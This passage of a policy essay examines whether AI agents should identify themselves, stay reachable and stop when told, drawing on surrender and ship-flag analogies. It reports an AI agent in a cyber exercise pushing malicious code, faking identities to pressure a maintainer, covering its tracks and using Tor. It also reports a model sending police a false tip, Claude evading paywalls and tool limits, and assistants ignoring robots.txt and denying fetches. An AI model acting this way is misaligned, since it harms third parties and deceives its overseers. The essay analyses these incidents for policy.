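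A single register has an advantage over the maritime system, because a provider that the FTC removed could not move to a laxer registry, as tankers have done. But a provider removed unfairly would also have no other register to join, so the quality of the appeal process would matter more. Its users would lose less than a stateless ship's owner does, because they could shop for themselves or appoint another agent.

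The comparison is weakest on enforcement. A patrol aircraft can still see a tanker that has lost its flag, but an agent whose provider loses its registration could go back to working through its user's browser, where the platform might not notice it. Even if the platform did notice, it would probably have no claim against the provider under the CFAA after the August ruling. Honest providers would therefore have a strong reason to register only if the official interface worked better than the browser.

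## What an AI agent can signal about its intentions

A platform can find out who provides a registered agent and which user it represents, but not what the agent is about to do. When a soldier raises his hands, the enemy can assume that he has intentions, knows what they are and will probably act on them. Each of these assumptions is open to question for an AI agent.

### Does an AI agent have intentions?

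Many legal rules depend on what someone meant to do. For example, an American newspaper that publishes a damaging falsehood about a senator is liable only if it knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depended on intention, people could escape it by using machines.

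Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies. Courts could presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could disregard intention and ask whether the people who designed, trained or used the system took reasonable care. The law sometimes spares people this stricter second test to protect their liberty, because a speaker who fears being sued over an honest mistake may keep quiet. They argue that software has no such liberty to protect.

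In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law has never needed to know directly what anyone was thinking. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man claimed he had signed away his farm as a joke. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay report experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing a goal as their tools failed and developed negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. They conclude that courts can treat such conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without treating the agent as conscious or as a legal person.

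Both sides hold humans responsible and let courts ascribe intentions to software. They differ more on whether an agent's goals are worth examining. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that developers should design agents to obey human laws, which assumes that legal rules can influence what an agent does. Gervais and Nay's view is more useful to someone dealing with an agent, because that person needs to predict its behaviour and can do so without knowing whether it has a mind.

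### Four things an agent could signal

An agent could signal its assigned task, the limits of its authority, its next action, or that it has stopped. For example, an agent buying a second-hand bicycle for Maria could signal that she lets it spend up to €300.

Maria knows what task she gave the agent, but Sam, at the shop, can rely only on what the agent says unless she has signed something. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as announced in 2025, lets a user sign a "mandate" that records her instructions, such as the product and a maximum price. A seller can check the signature, which proves that Maria gave the instructions but not that the agent is following them.

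Her bank can enforce the limit on the agent's authority by declining any payment above €300. Other services can enforce limits with access tokens, but many agents do not use them. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), points out that the Model Context Protocol still treats authorisation as optional. An agent typically presents its user's own credentials, so a shop or bank cannot tell when a request exceeds what she allowed. The brief recommends short-lived, single-task credentials that show who the user is, who controls the agent and what the agent may do.

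An agent can signal its next action by showing Maria the basket and the price and waiting for her approval. This signal is reliable only if the software blocks the purchase until she answers. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, an AI security researcher at Meta reported in February 2026 that her agent had deleted emails after she told it to recommend deletions and wait. The agent was able to delete emails without approval, and the researcher's instruction was the only safeguard.

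An agent's signal that it has stopped is the hardest for an outsider to check. The Agent2Agent Protocol lets one agent ask another to cancel a task, and the second can report that it has done so, but the first cannot see whether a copy is still running. The company that hosts the agent can check, and a service can revoke the agent's credentials so that any remaining copy can no longer use them. Everyone else has to wait and see what happens, as a soldier does when an enemy puts his hands up.

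| Signal | Who can check it | How | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Seller or payment company | The user's signature on a mandate | Whether the agent is following it |
| Limits of authority | Bank or website | Spending caps and restricted tokens | What the agent may do within the limits |
| Next action | User, or whoever must accept the action | A preview that blocks the action until someone approves it | Whether the person approving it understands it |
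| Having stopped | The agent's host | Running programs and logs | Whether copies are running elsewhere |

### When a declaration is worth believing

An AI agent's statement that its purpose is good is weak evidence if a dishonest agent can make it as easily as an honest one. The statement is informative only if harmful and harmless agents differ in how often they make it, just as an aircraft's silence when a warship calls it is informative only if hostile and harmless aircraft differ in how often they fail to answer. Harmful agents have no reason to make the statement less often if they can lie without penalty.

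Liability can deter false declarations by making them unprofitable. If a false declaration earns an operator $1,000 and investigators catch one in ten, the penalty must exceed $10,000 to make lying unprofitable on average. The operator or provider should face that penalty, as Ayres and Balkin's approach implies, because an agent may not change its behaviour to avoid a fine. Even a large penalty will not deter operators who cannot be traced.

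A signed mandate makes someone responsible for the declaration. If Maria signed a mandate to buy a bicycle for up to €300, she cannot plausibly deny it later. A fraudster can also sign an innocent-looking mandate, so the signature is most useful when the seller can trace the signer.

A technical limit is stronger because nobody has to believe the agent. If the bank won't pay more than €300, Sam doesn't have to worry about whether the agent will stay within that limit. The weakness is that many harmful acts, such as posting a false comment, need no special permission.

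A reachable human can explain what the agent is for and correct its mistakes. In a paper abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that position.

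A duty to provide a contact would therefore be most useful alongside a duty to be able to stop the agent. If an agent is damaging someone's website on Saturday, a support address that nobody reads until Monday does not help. These duties need not apply equally to every agent. An agent that can change other people's software should have an emergency number, but one that compares train times can do without it. The receiver can also test this signal by calling the number, whereas he cannot test a statement of purpose.

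### Whose interests does the agent serve?

An agent may truthfully say that it acts for Maria and still favour its provider. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. Their main real-world example is Amazon's "Buy for Me", launched in April 2025, which buys products from other retailers' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. Amazon has since made it part of an assistant that draws on the user's shopping history. According to the brief, users do not learn how the assistant weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. This shows that Amazon has an incentive to steer users, but not that it does so.

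No American rule specifically requires companies to disclose such conflicts of interest for AI agents. The brief supports disclosure but considers it insufficient, because a user cannot see the options her agent rejected. It proposes a duty of loyalty for developers and for the companies that run agents for consumers. They would have to:

- disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent;
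- keep it from steering users towards affiliated products in ways that materially harm them;
- use the data it collects only for the user's task, unless she consents to more;
- get her consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The duty would cover only what the user had delegated, and would apply first in fields such as health care and finance. Genasci Smith and colleagues think Congress would have to create it, because courts recognise an agency relationship only where the principal directly controls what the agent does. They would not rely on private lawsuits to enforce it, since users rarely notice this kind of disloyalty and usually lose little each time.

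The proposal helps Maria but does little for Sam. A perfectly loyal agent might even treat him worse, by inventing a rival offer to get her a lower price. Human lawyers owe loyalty to their clients but must not lie to other people on their behalf. Agents need a similar limit, and a signal that an agent is loyal to its user gives no one else a reason to trust it.

### The agent that made fake accounts

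In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several AI models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off safety filters. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

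UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case, in which an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

The challenger, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer about the code, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Carrier Management (2026), citing a Reuters interview with him, reports that two other accounts replied with detailed arguments that he was wrong. He assumed he had caught a human hacker. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he said.

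An AI label would have corrected that assumption, but the maintainer had already seen through the code. A sign that the accounts had a common source would have been more useful, because he could have ignored their apparent support. An agent posing as several people will not disclose that connection, so the platform would have to detect it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, provide some evidence on whether the maintainer could have learned anything by asking the agent if it was about to harm him. They took a summary of the agent's work up to the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, and in others they asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

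With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every observed run. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would cause real harm. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question, and was clear in only three models when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

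The answers and the attacks came from separate runs, so the experiment does not show an agent lying about its plans. The result is almost as bad for the maintainer as a lie would be, because a correct answer about what would be harmful did not predict what the model would do. Mythos 5 also often reasoned, wrongly, that the maintainer was simulated. It treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as one clue, although real developers also use such files. An agent might therefore sincerely declare that it was only taking part in an exercise and still attack a real person.

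The most helpful signal was the proposed change itself. On GitHub, which hosted the project, a maintainer can see what a proposed change will do before accepting it. According to the AISI report, a member of the public opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment, and a human maintainer refused it. The report credits human vigilance and warns that the margin was narrow in several cases.

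The episode might have ended sooner if the student had known whom to call, because AISI's staff could have acted on his complaint. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, but AISI learned of them only when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Asking the agent to provide contact details would not have worked, and even a label that AISI attached to its own network's traffic could have been lost once the agent used Tor. Tighter control of the agent's internet access, which AISI now plans, would have been more reliable.

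### The false murder tip

In the second incident, which involved no plan to attack anyone, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. The page contained no description of the killer, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the model claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" nearby.

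Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam in their records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They first heard of it when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

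In this case, a label saying that the submission was an automated test and giving a contact at Anthropic would have let the police delete it and complain the same day. Such a label is credible even though it takes no effort to add, because hardly anyone gains by falsely claiming that a murder tip is a test. The company's software could have added it automatically. Blocking form submissions would have been better, since the police had no use for a fake tip even if it was labelled.

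The tip also shows why the legal theories matter. False-report offences typically require the person reporting to know the information is false, and it is hard to say what Haiku knew. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court could instead ask whether it was reasonable to let a model perform invented tasks on live websites without preventing it from submitting forms. The gap in the instructions suggests that this was unreasonable.

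### Do agents obey instructions to stay out?

Websites can also send signals to agents. The most common is robots.txt, a plain-text file that lists the pages automated visitors should not request. It works only if the visitor's software looks for it and complies, because the file does not block anyone.

Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a small test of 12 AI assistants. The testers gave each assistant two secret web addresses, one of which was listed in robots.txt as off limits to automated visitors. Each page contained a unique reference number that an assistant could report only if it had read the page. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not open the forbidden page, but the other nine did. Several disguised themselves as ordinary browsers, and one used 17 internet addresses in different countries for a single request.

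The test covered one website on one occasion, and the products may have changed since. Providers often argue that robots.txt is meant for programs that collect pages in bulk, and that an assistant opening one link for a user is more like a browser. That argument has some force, but it does not explain why an assistant would pretend to be several people in different countries. In the test, some assistants also claimed they could not reach pages that the server's records showed they had already fetched. An agent's statement that it stayed out of a site is therefore less reliable than the site's own records.

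A model that obeys robots.txt in a simple test may still ignore other restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-reading tool. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in the report to what it calls persistence, where Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A model may therefore be most likely to ignore a site's instruction when following it would prevent the model from finishing its task.

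Making agents obey every instruction on a website would let attackers take control of them by hiding instructions in web pages. Mythos 5 itself planted instructions for other AI systems during the July incident. A safer rule would have an agent obey a site's instructions only if they restrict what it does on that site. The agent would leave when told to, but would ignore an order to send the site its user's password or to stop comparing prices elsewhere. The provider should be responsible for failures, because it decides whether the agent looks for such instructions. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the duty by building an agent that never reads them, just as an army could avoid its duty to accept surrender by sending a weapon that cannot recognise it.

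## The case for and against a general duty on AI agents to identify themselves

If an agent ignores a website's instructions, the site's owner can complain to its provider only if he knows who that is. Today's disclosure laws would seldom tell him, because most of them cover only certain sales, states or kinds of chatbot. A general duty would require any AI agent that deals with other people to identify itself. The argument for it has five premises:

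1. People owe different treatment to different actors.
2. They often cannot tell which kind of actor they are dealing with.
3. The agent's side can signal more cheaply than others can investigate.
4. The signal can be reliable.
5. The cost of a failure can fall on someone able to prevent it.

Someone who accepts all five premises should want the law to put the burden of identification on the agent's side. There is a serious objection to each, and some of the replies support only a narrower duty.

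### Should people treat machines differently?

Sam, at the bicycle shop, might reasonably give a nervous customer extra time to explain a fault but give an agent none. He might also check an agent's complaint more carefully, because an agent can send the same complaint to a hundred shops with little effort. But he might also treat the agent worse for no good reason, which would harm the person it represents.

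*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) measured how being identified as AI affects a player's earnings. Groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. All 2,234 participants were human, but some were presented to the others as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less. When players presented as human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Most of the earnings gap came from getting worse terms, not from being left out of deals, so a rule that only guaranteed agents a place in negotiations would not remove it. Telling players that the AI acted for a human made little difference.

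Other experiments suggest when the penalty appears. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up something of their own to punish people who had used language models. They punished people who only reported low use more harshly than people whose low use they could see. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that an AI label had no detectable effect on cooperation in groups whose members saw only anonymous totals. The penalty may therefore depend on whether people can single out the machine, as Sam can when he decides on a refund.

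Sam may still have a right to know that he is dealing with an AI agent. A law could require the agent to disclose this and also forbid the shop from using it as a reason to refuse a refund it owes. It would be much more difficult to stop Sam from bargaining harder over a price, since he may normally bargain as he likes. That remaining disadvantage is a reason to require disclosure only where the recipient has some use for it.

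### Labels that everyone ignores

People often mistake agents for humans, but they may stop doing so. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. If people come to expect machines everywhere, they will learn nothing from a label that identifies an agent as a machine.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that tended to flatter and agree with its users. A permanent banner stating only that the system was an AI did not significantly change how users saw it, compared with no label. Banners that warned of flattery made people trust it slightly less, but had little effect on whether they followed its advice.

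Familiarity with AI agents might at least reduce discrimination against their users. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, in which attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and machine writing. So if agents become so common that people assume they are dealing with one, the label may no longer hurt agents' users, but it would also no longer inform anyone.

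Until then, a label is most useful where people still expect a human, such as on the telephone. Elsewhere, a duty to answer truthfully might be enough. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that a model could play a role, such as a customer support agent, but would always admit to being an AI when asked directly. This avoids filling every page with notices. But a duty to answer doesn't help someone who never thinks to ask, so an AI caller with a convincing human voice should still have to say that it is an AI at the start of the call.

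If agents have no duty to identify themselves, people may instead have to prove that they are not agents. Hadfield and colleagues worry about the friction that identity systems create for people who must do this. Someone who only wants to return a bicycle, for example, should not have to prove that they are human.

### Anonymity and free speech

Adding "I am an AI agent" to an email takes almost no effort, while the recipient could spend an afternoon trying to work out who wrote it. But this comparison of effort doesn't include what the sender may lose by giving up anonymity.

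In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 under a law that required campaign literature to carry a name and address. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Supreme Court struck the law down, holding that the First Amendment protects an author's choice to remain anonymous.

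Lawyers disagree about whether this reasoning extends to machines. *Everything Is Not Terminator* argues that the First Amendment protects speech from nonhuman speakers, and that making a bot disclose that it is a bot is like making a person give her name. *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) would instead tie free speech to human speakers and listeners. The second view is more convincing here. McIntyre's neighbours could have retaliated against her if they had known who she was, but a statement that a machine wrote a leaflet identifies no one. A duty to name the principal is different, because it would require the same information as the Ohio law.

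Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, accept that a label by itself neither censors nor unmasks anybody, but argue that enforcing a labelling rule could do both. They imagine a Twitter account that keeps criticising a local politician, who reports it as an illegal bot. If a person runs the account, she may have to reveal who she is to prove that she is human. Holding a conversation is no longer enough to prove this, because machines can now do that too.

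The risk is greater when a law makes platforms judge such accusations. An early draft of California's bot law would have given them 72 hours to decide whether to label or remove a suspected bot, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*. The essay points out that platforms usually remove material rather than risk a penalty, and people already use complaint systems to silence activists. Software that looks for unusual typing could also mislabel disabled people who dictate their posts. Lamo and Calo suggest that a platform or another trusted body could certify that an account belongs to a human without naming her. A disclosure law should require prosecutors to accept that certificate, because it would not protect her otherwise.

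Lamo and Calo also fear that labels would make all machine speech easy to find and block, including by foreign governments that dislike criticism. Some art depends on uncertainty about who made it. Their example is @MagicRealismBot, an account that posts story ideas and may or may not be automated.

American courts are also becoming less predictable about laws that compel companies to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts treat compelled disclosures most leniently when they are commercial, factual and uncontroversial. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Californian law that makes developers summarise their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, but he applied a stricter test than courts have traditionally used for such disclosures and warned that xAI might still win. An AI agent that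 says it is a machine is stating a plain fact, so a duty to say so should be fairly safe from legal challenge in sales. In politics or art, the government would need a much stronger justification.

This favours separate duties for separate settings, as Lamo and Calo recommend. The Knight Institute's essay likewise praises California's 2019 law for being narrow. *I Smell a Bot*, a student comment on the same law, suggests widening the law's commercial part so that legislators need not single out political speech.

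### Keeping the user's affairs private

A duty to name the principal can expose private information about them. If Maria's agent has to name her when it asks six clinics about addiction treatment, each clinic learns that she may be seeking it, even if she never becomes a patient.

Hadfield and colleagues propose a compromise that works like a licence plate. The agent's principal registers with a third party, which issues a "pairwise pseudonymous" identifier. In identity systems, "pairwise" normally means a different identifier for each organisation, so the clinics could not discover by comparing records that they had heard from the same person. An organisation could ignore the identifier, check that it was valid, or ask for more information before a risky transaction. A neutral body could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through legal process after an agent had caused harm.

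The plan makes the registry a tempting target for hackers and governments. Attackers could also use identifiers to target particular agents and their users, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists as an unsolved problem. Chan and colleagues would limit the danger by attaching a user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as work on critical infrastructure, and perhaps showing it only to the authorities. That seems a sensible default, since a clinic does not need a caller's name to answer a general question, whether the caller is a person or an AI agent.

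### Fraudsters who leave the label off

Fraudsters will not label their agents, and a disclosure law may make it easier for those agents to pass as people. Suppose a shop receives 100 unlabelled emails, 50 from people, 40 from honest agents and 10 from fraudsters' agents. If a new law makes the honest agents label their emails, 60 unlabelled emails remain, and 50 of them come from people. The chance that an unlabelled email comes from a person rises from 50% to 83%, which gives the shop more reason to believe that a fraudster's agent is a person.

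| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Emails without a label | 100 | 60 |
| Share of these from machines | 50% | 17% |
| Share of these from fraudsters | 10% | 17% |

An unlabelled email is now more likely to come from a person, but also more likely to come from a fraudster, so the shop should be more careful with it. People seem to be less careful instead. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes research in which items without a warning gained credibility when others carried one, even after researchers had explained their labelling policy. That research concerned disputed content, not emails from agents, but the mistake would be the same.

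The law can make evasion harder by requiring the signal in more than one place. As *Disclosure By Design* points out, a fraudster can easily leave an AI badge off his website. If the model also discloses that it is an AI when asked, he must find a different model or alter this one. He may be able to do so. Arbel and colleagues cite a public version of an OpenAI model from which volunteers had removed most of the safeguards.

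Arbel and colleagues want to require agents that take economically significant actions to have credentials, and to require businesses to check those credentials. The group doubts that voluntary checks would be enough, because some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and sometimes both buyer and seller want secrecy. Voluntary checks also don't help a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, who never had a chance to make one.

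Credentials protect against fraud much better than labels do, because a bank can refuse a payment request that lacks a credential. But requiring credentials for every email would be too burdensome. Labels can still help people deal with honest agents, as long as nobody takes a missing label as proof that the sender is human.

### Who can prevent a failure?

A programmer who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot see who runs it or label the emails it sends. If she were liable for every unlabelled message, she might stop publishing, while large companies that host their own models could comply fairly easily. The EU AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its rules, but not from Article 50. Article 50(1) is less of a burden for someone who publishes only a model, because a model by itself is just a component of the kind of system it covers.

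Each party's duty should therefore depend on what it controls. Whoever connects the model to a mailbox and a telephone line can add the disclosure. A developer who publishes only the model could reasonably be required to make it answer honestly by default, but not to police how others use it. The rules should also be simple enough for someone who builds an agent for her own use and has no compliance department.

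Some agents may have no one in control. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, compares agents to dogs and wolves. Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but nobody is responsible for a wolf. Weinstock expects some agents to become wolves, because layers of agents reporting to other agents may hide any link to a person, and others to be strays that keep running after their task has ended.

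Fines cannot work as a deterrent when an agent has no owner, so Weinstock suggests controlling entry. A bank's website could exclude any agent that does not identify its owner, and a shop could let such agents browse but not buy. Chan and colleagues are more lenient, and would let agents without identifiers keep using services, though perhaps more slowly when they make financial transactions. The stricter rule suits banks, but on most other sites it would exclude harmless tools to stop ownerless agents that can do little damage there. Neither rule compensates victims, so some losses caused by ownerless agents will go unpaid unless insurers or the state cover them.

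### What soldiers and shipowners have at stake

A soldier who does not surrender clearly may die, and a shipowner may lose a tanker that has no valid flag, so both have strong reasons to signal properly even without the threat of prosecution. An AI agent has no life or property of its own to lose, unless the law lets it run a company, as Arbel and colleagues propose. According to Hadfield and colleagues, Argentina's Congress is considering a bill to create such companies, and a similar proposal was made in Delaware in July 2026. Until such companies exist and their agents demonstrably respond to penalties, the penalty for a missing signal has to fall on a person.

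The older signals also mostly protect whoever gives them, so the main temptation is to fake them. With an AI label, the temptation is to leave it off, because it protects the receiver and may cost the agent's user money. A missing label is harder to police than a fake signal. A navy can check a suspicious flag against a register, but Sam has no reason to check Maria's email if he never suspects that it came from a machine.

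The closest older parallel is the soldier's duty to distinguish himself from civilians, which mainly protects other people but gives him immunity if he complies. The AI AGENT Act similarly offers agents access in return for registration. A disclosure duty that offers nothing in return relies entirely on enforcement, which is difficult when the breach is invisible. Businesses could encourage disclosure by giving agents that identify themselves a faster queue or a dedicated address.

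### Five duties and one refund

Suppose Maria's second-hand bicycle breaks after a week and the law entitles her to a refund. She asks her agent to get it. The agent emails the shop, phones two days later because nobody has replied, and then posts a one-star review.

Requiring an agent to say that it is a machine adds little burden in the email, where EU law already requires this disclosure, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also concludes. The duty is more useful on the telephone, where a natural voice would lead Sam to assume that he was talking to a person. It is less useful for the review, because readers mainly want to know whether the reviewer bought a bicycle, and a confirmed purchase would help them more than an AI label. In the United States, the *AI Labeling Act* (2026), a Senate bill, would let the Federal Trade Commission seek penalties against anyone who broke its labelling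 rules.

A duty to name an answerable person hardly affects Maria's privacy in the email or the call, because Sam must know whose bicycle to refund. He also needs some assurance that the agent really acts for her. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the law treats a human agent as promising that he has authority. Software cannot pay Sam if that promise is false, so an order number or a signed credential would give him better assurance. Blycha and colleagues would let organisations refuse all unregistered customer agents, as organisations already do with unverified customers, and argue that Maria would benefit from a verifiable record of what her agent had done. Refusing unregistered agents is reasonable when a customer is opening an account, but with a refund it would let a shop delay paying a debt because the customer's software was unregistered.

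Naming Maria in the review would do the most harm. She may have good reasons not to tell everyone online where she shops, and the reasoning in *McIntyre* applies most strongly to opinions addressed to the public. A pseudonym that the review site can trace would be enough.

The duty to stay reachable matters if the agent malfunctions and calls the shop every ten minutes. The identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose are meant partly to show whom to contact to shut down a faulty system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open whether someone who holds an agent's identifier should be allowed to contact it. An angry shopkeeper could misuse Maria's telephone number, but the provider could solve this by running an emergency line and passing on messages.

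Under a ban on posing as a human or an official, the agent would have to say no if Sam asked, "Is that Maria?" It also could not claim to be calling from a consumer protection office to frighten him into paying. This duty has the most passionate supporters. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to outlaw both creating and passing along "counterfeit people", as Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reports. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats the call in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari proposed prison for executives who let bots pass as human, according to Mollman (2023) in *Tech execs should face ‘20 years in jail’*.

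Two American bills are more modest. H.R. 7757 would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and bar them from falsely claiming to be doctors or lawyers, according to IBTimes UK's *New Law Could Force AI Chatbots To Admit They're Not Human*. congress.wiki's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) describes a second bill, which would let states sue for up to $5,000 for each false claim to a professional licence. Neither bill's licence provision would cover a chatbot posing as a consumer official, though pretending to be a federal officer is already a crime.

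Of the five duties, the ban on posing is the easiest to defend. It forbids lying but lets the agent say nothing about its user, so it hardly threatens anonymity. Dennett's version is too broad, because a ban on creating counterfeit people could also cover fictional characters that deceive nobody. Twenty years in prison might suit an executive who knowingly sold agents to fraudsters, but it would be far too harsh for one whose product told Sam that it was Maria.

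A duty to stop when told must specify who can give the order. Maria should be able to end the task at any time, and the agent should stop by itself once the refund arrives, or it will become one of Weinstock's strays. Sam should be able to stop the telephone calls, after which the agent should use email or hand the matter back to Maria. He should not be able to stop the claim, since any debtor could then escape a persistent agent by telling it to go away. He also has no right to order an honest review taken down. Hadfield and colleagues support letting a principal withdraw an agent's authority, and discuss freezing the accounts of rogue agents.

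| Duty | Who supports it | Proposed consequences of breach |
|---|---|---|
| Say it is a machine | The EU; Lamo and Calo in narrow settings | Fines on providers in the EU; penalties under an American bill |
| Name an answerable person | The European Commission; Hadfield and colleagues, through a traceable pseudonym; Arbel and colleagues | Refusal of entry; exclusion from the financial system; liability for businesses that fail to check; criminal penalties for false credentials |
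| Stay reachable | Chan and colleagues | No specific penalty; possibly slower service for agents without an identifier |
| Never pose as a human or an official | Dennett, Harari and Marcus; two American bills in part | Up to $5,000 for each false professional claim; prison, in Harari's proposal |
| Stop when told | Hadfield and colleagues, through revocable authority | Loss of authority; frozen accounts |

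None of these proposals would cancel Maria's refund just because her agent failed to identify itself, which is right. The shop owes her the money because the bicycle broke, just as an army must spare an unmarked hospital because of the patients inside. She may not know that the agent left out the label. Any fine should fall on the provider, unless Maria removed the label herself, in which case she should pay a small fine.
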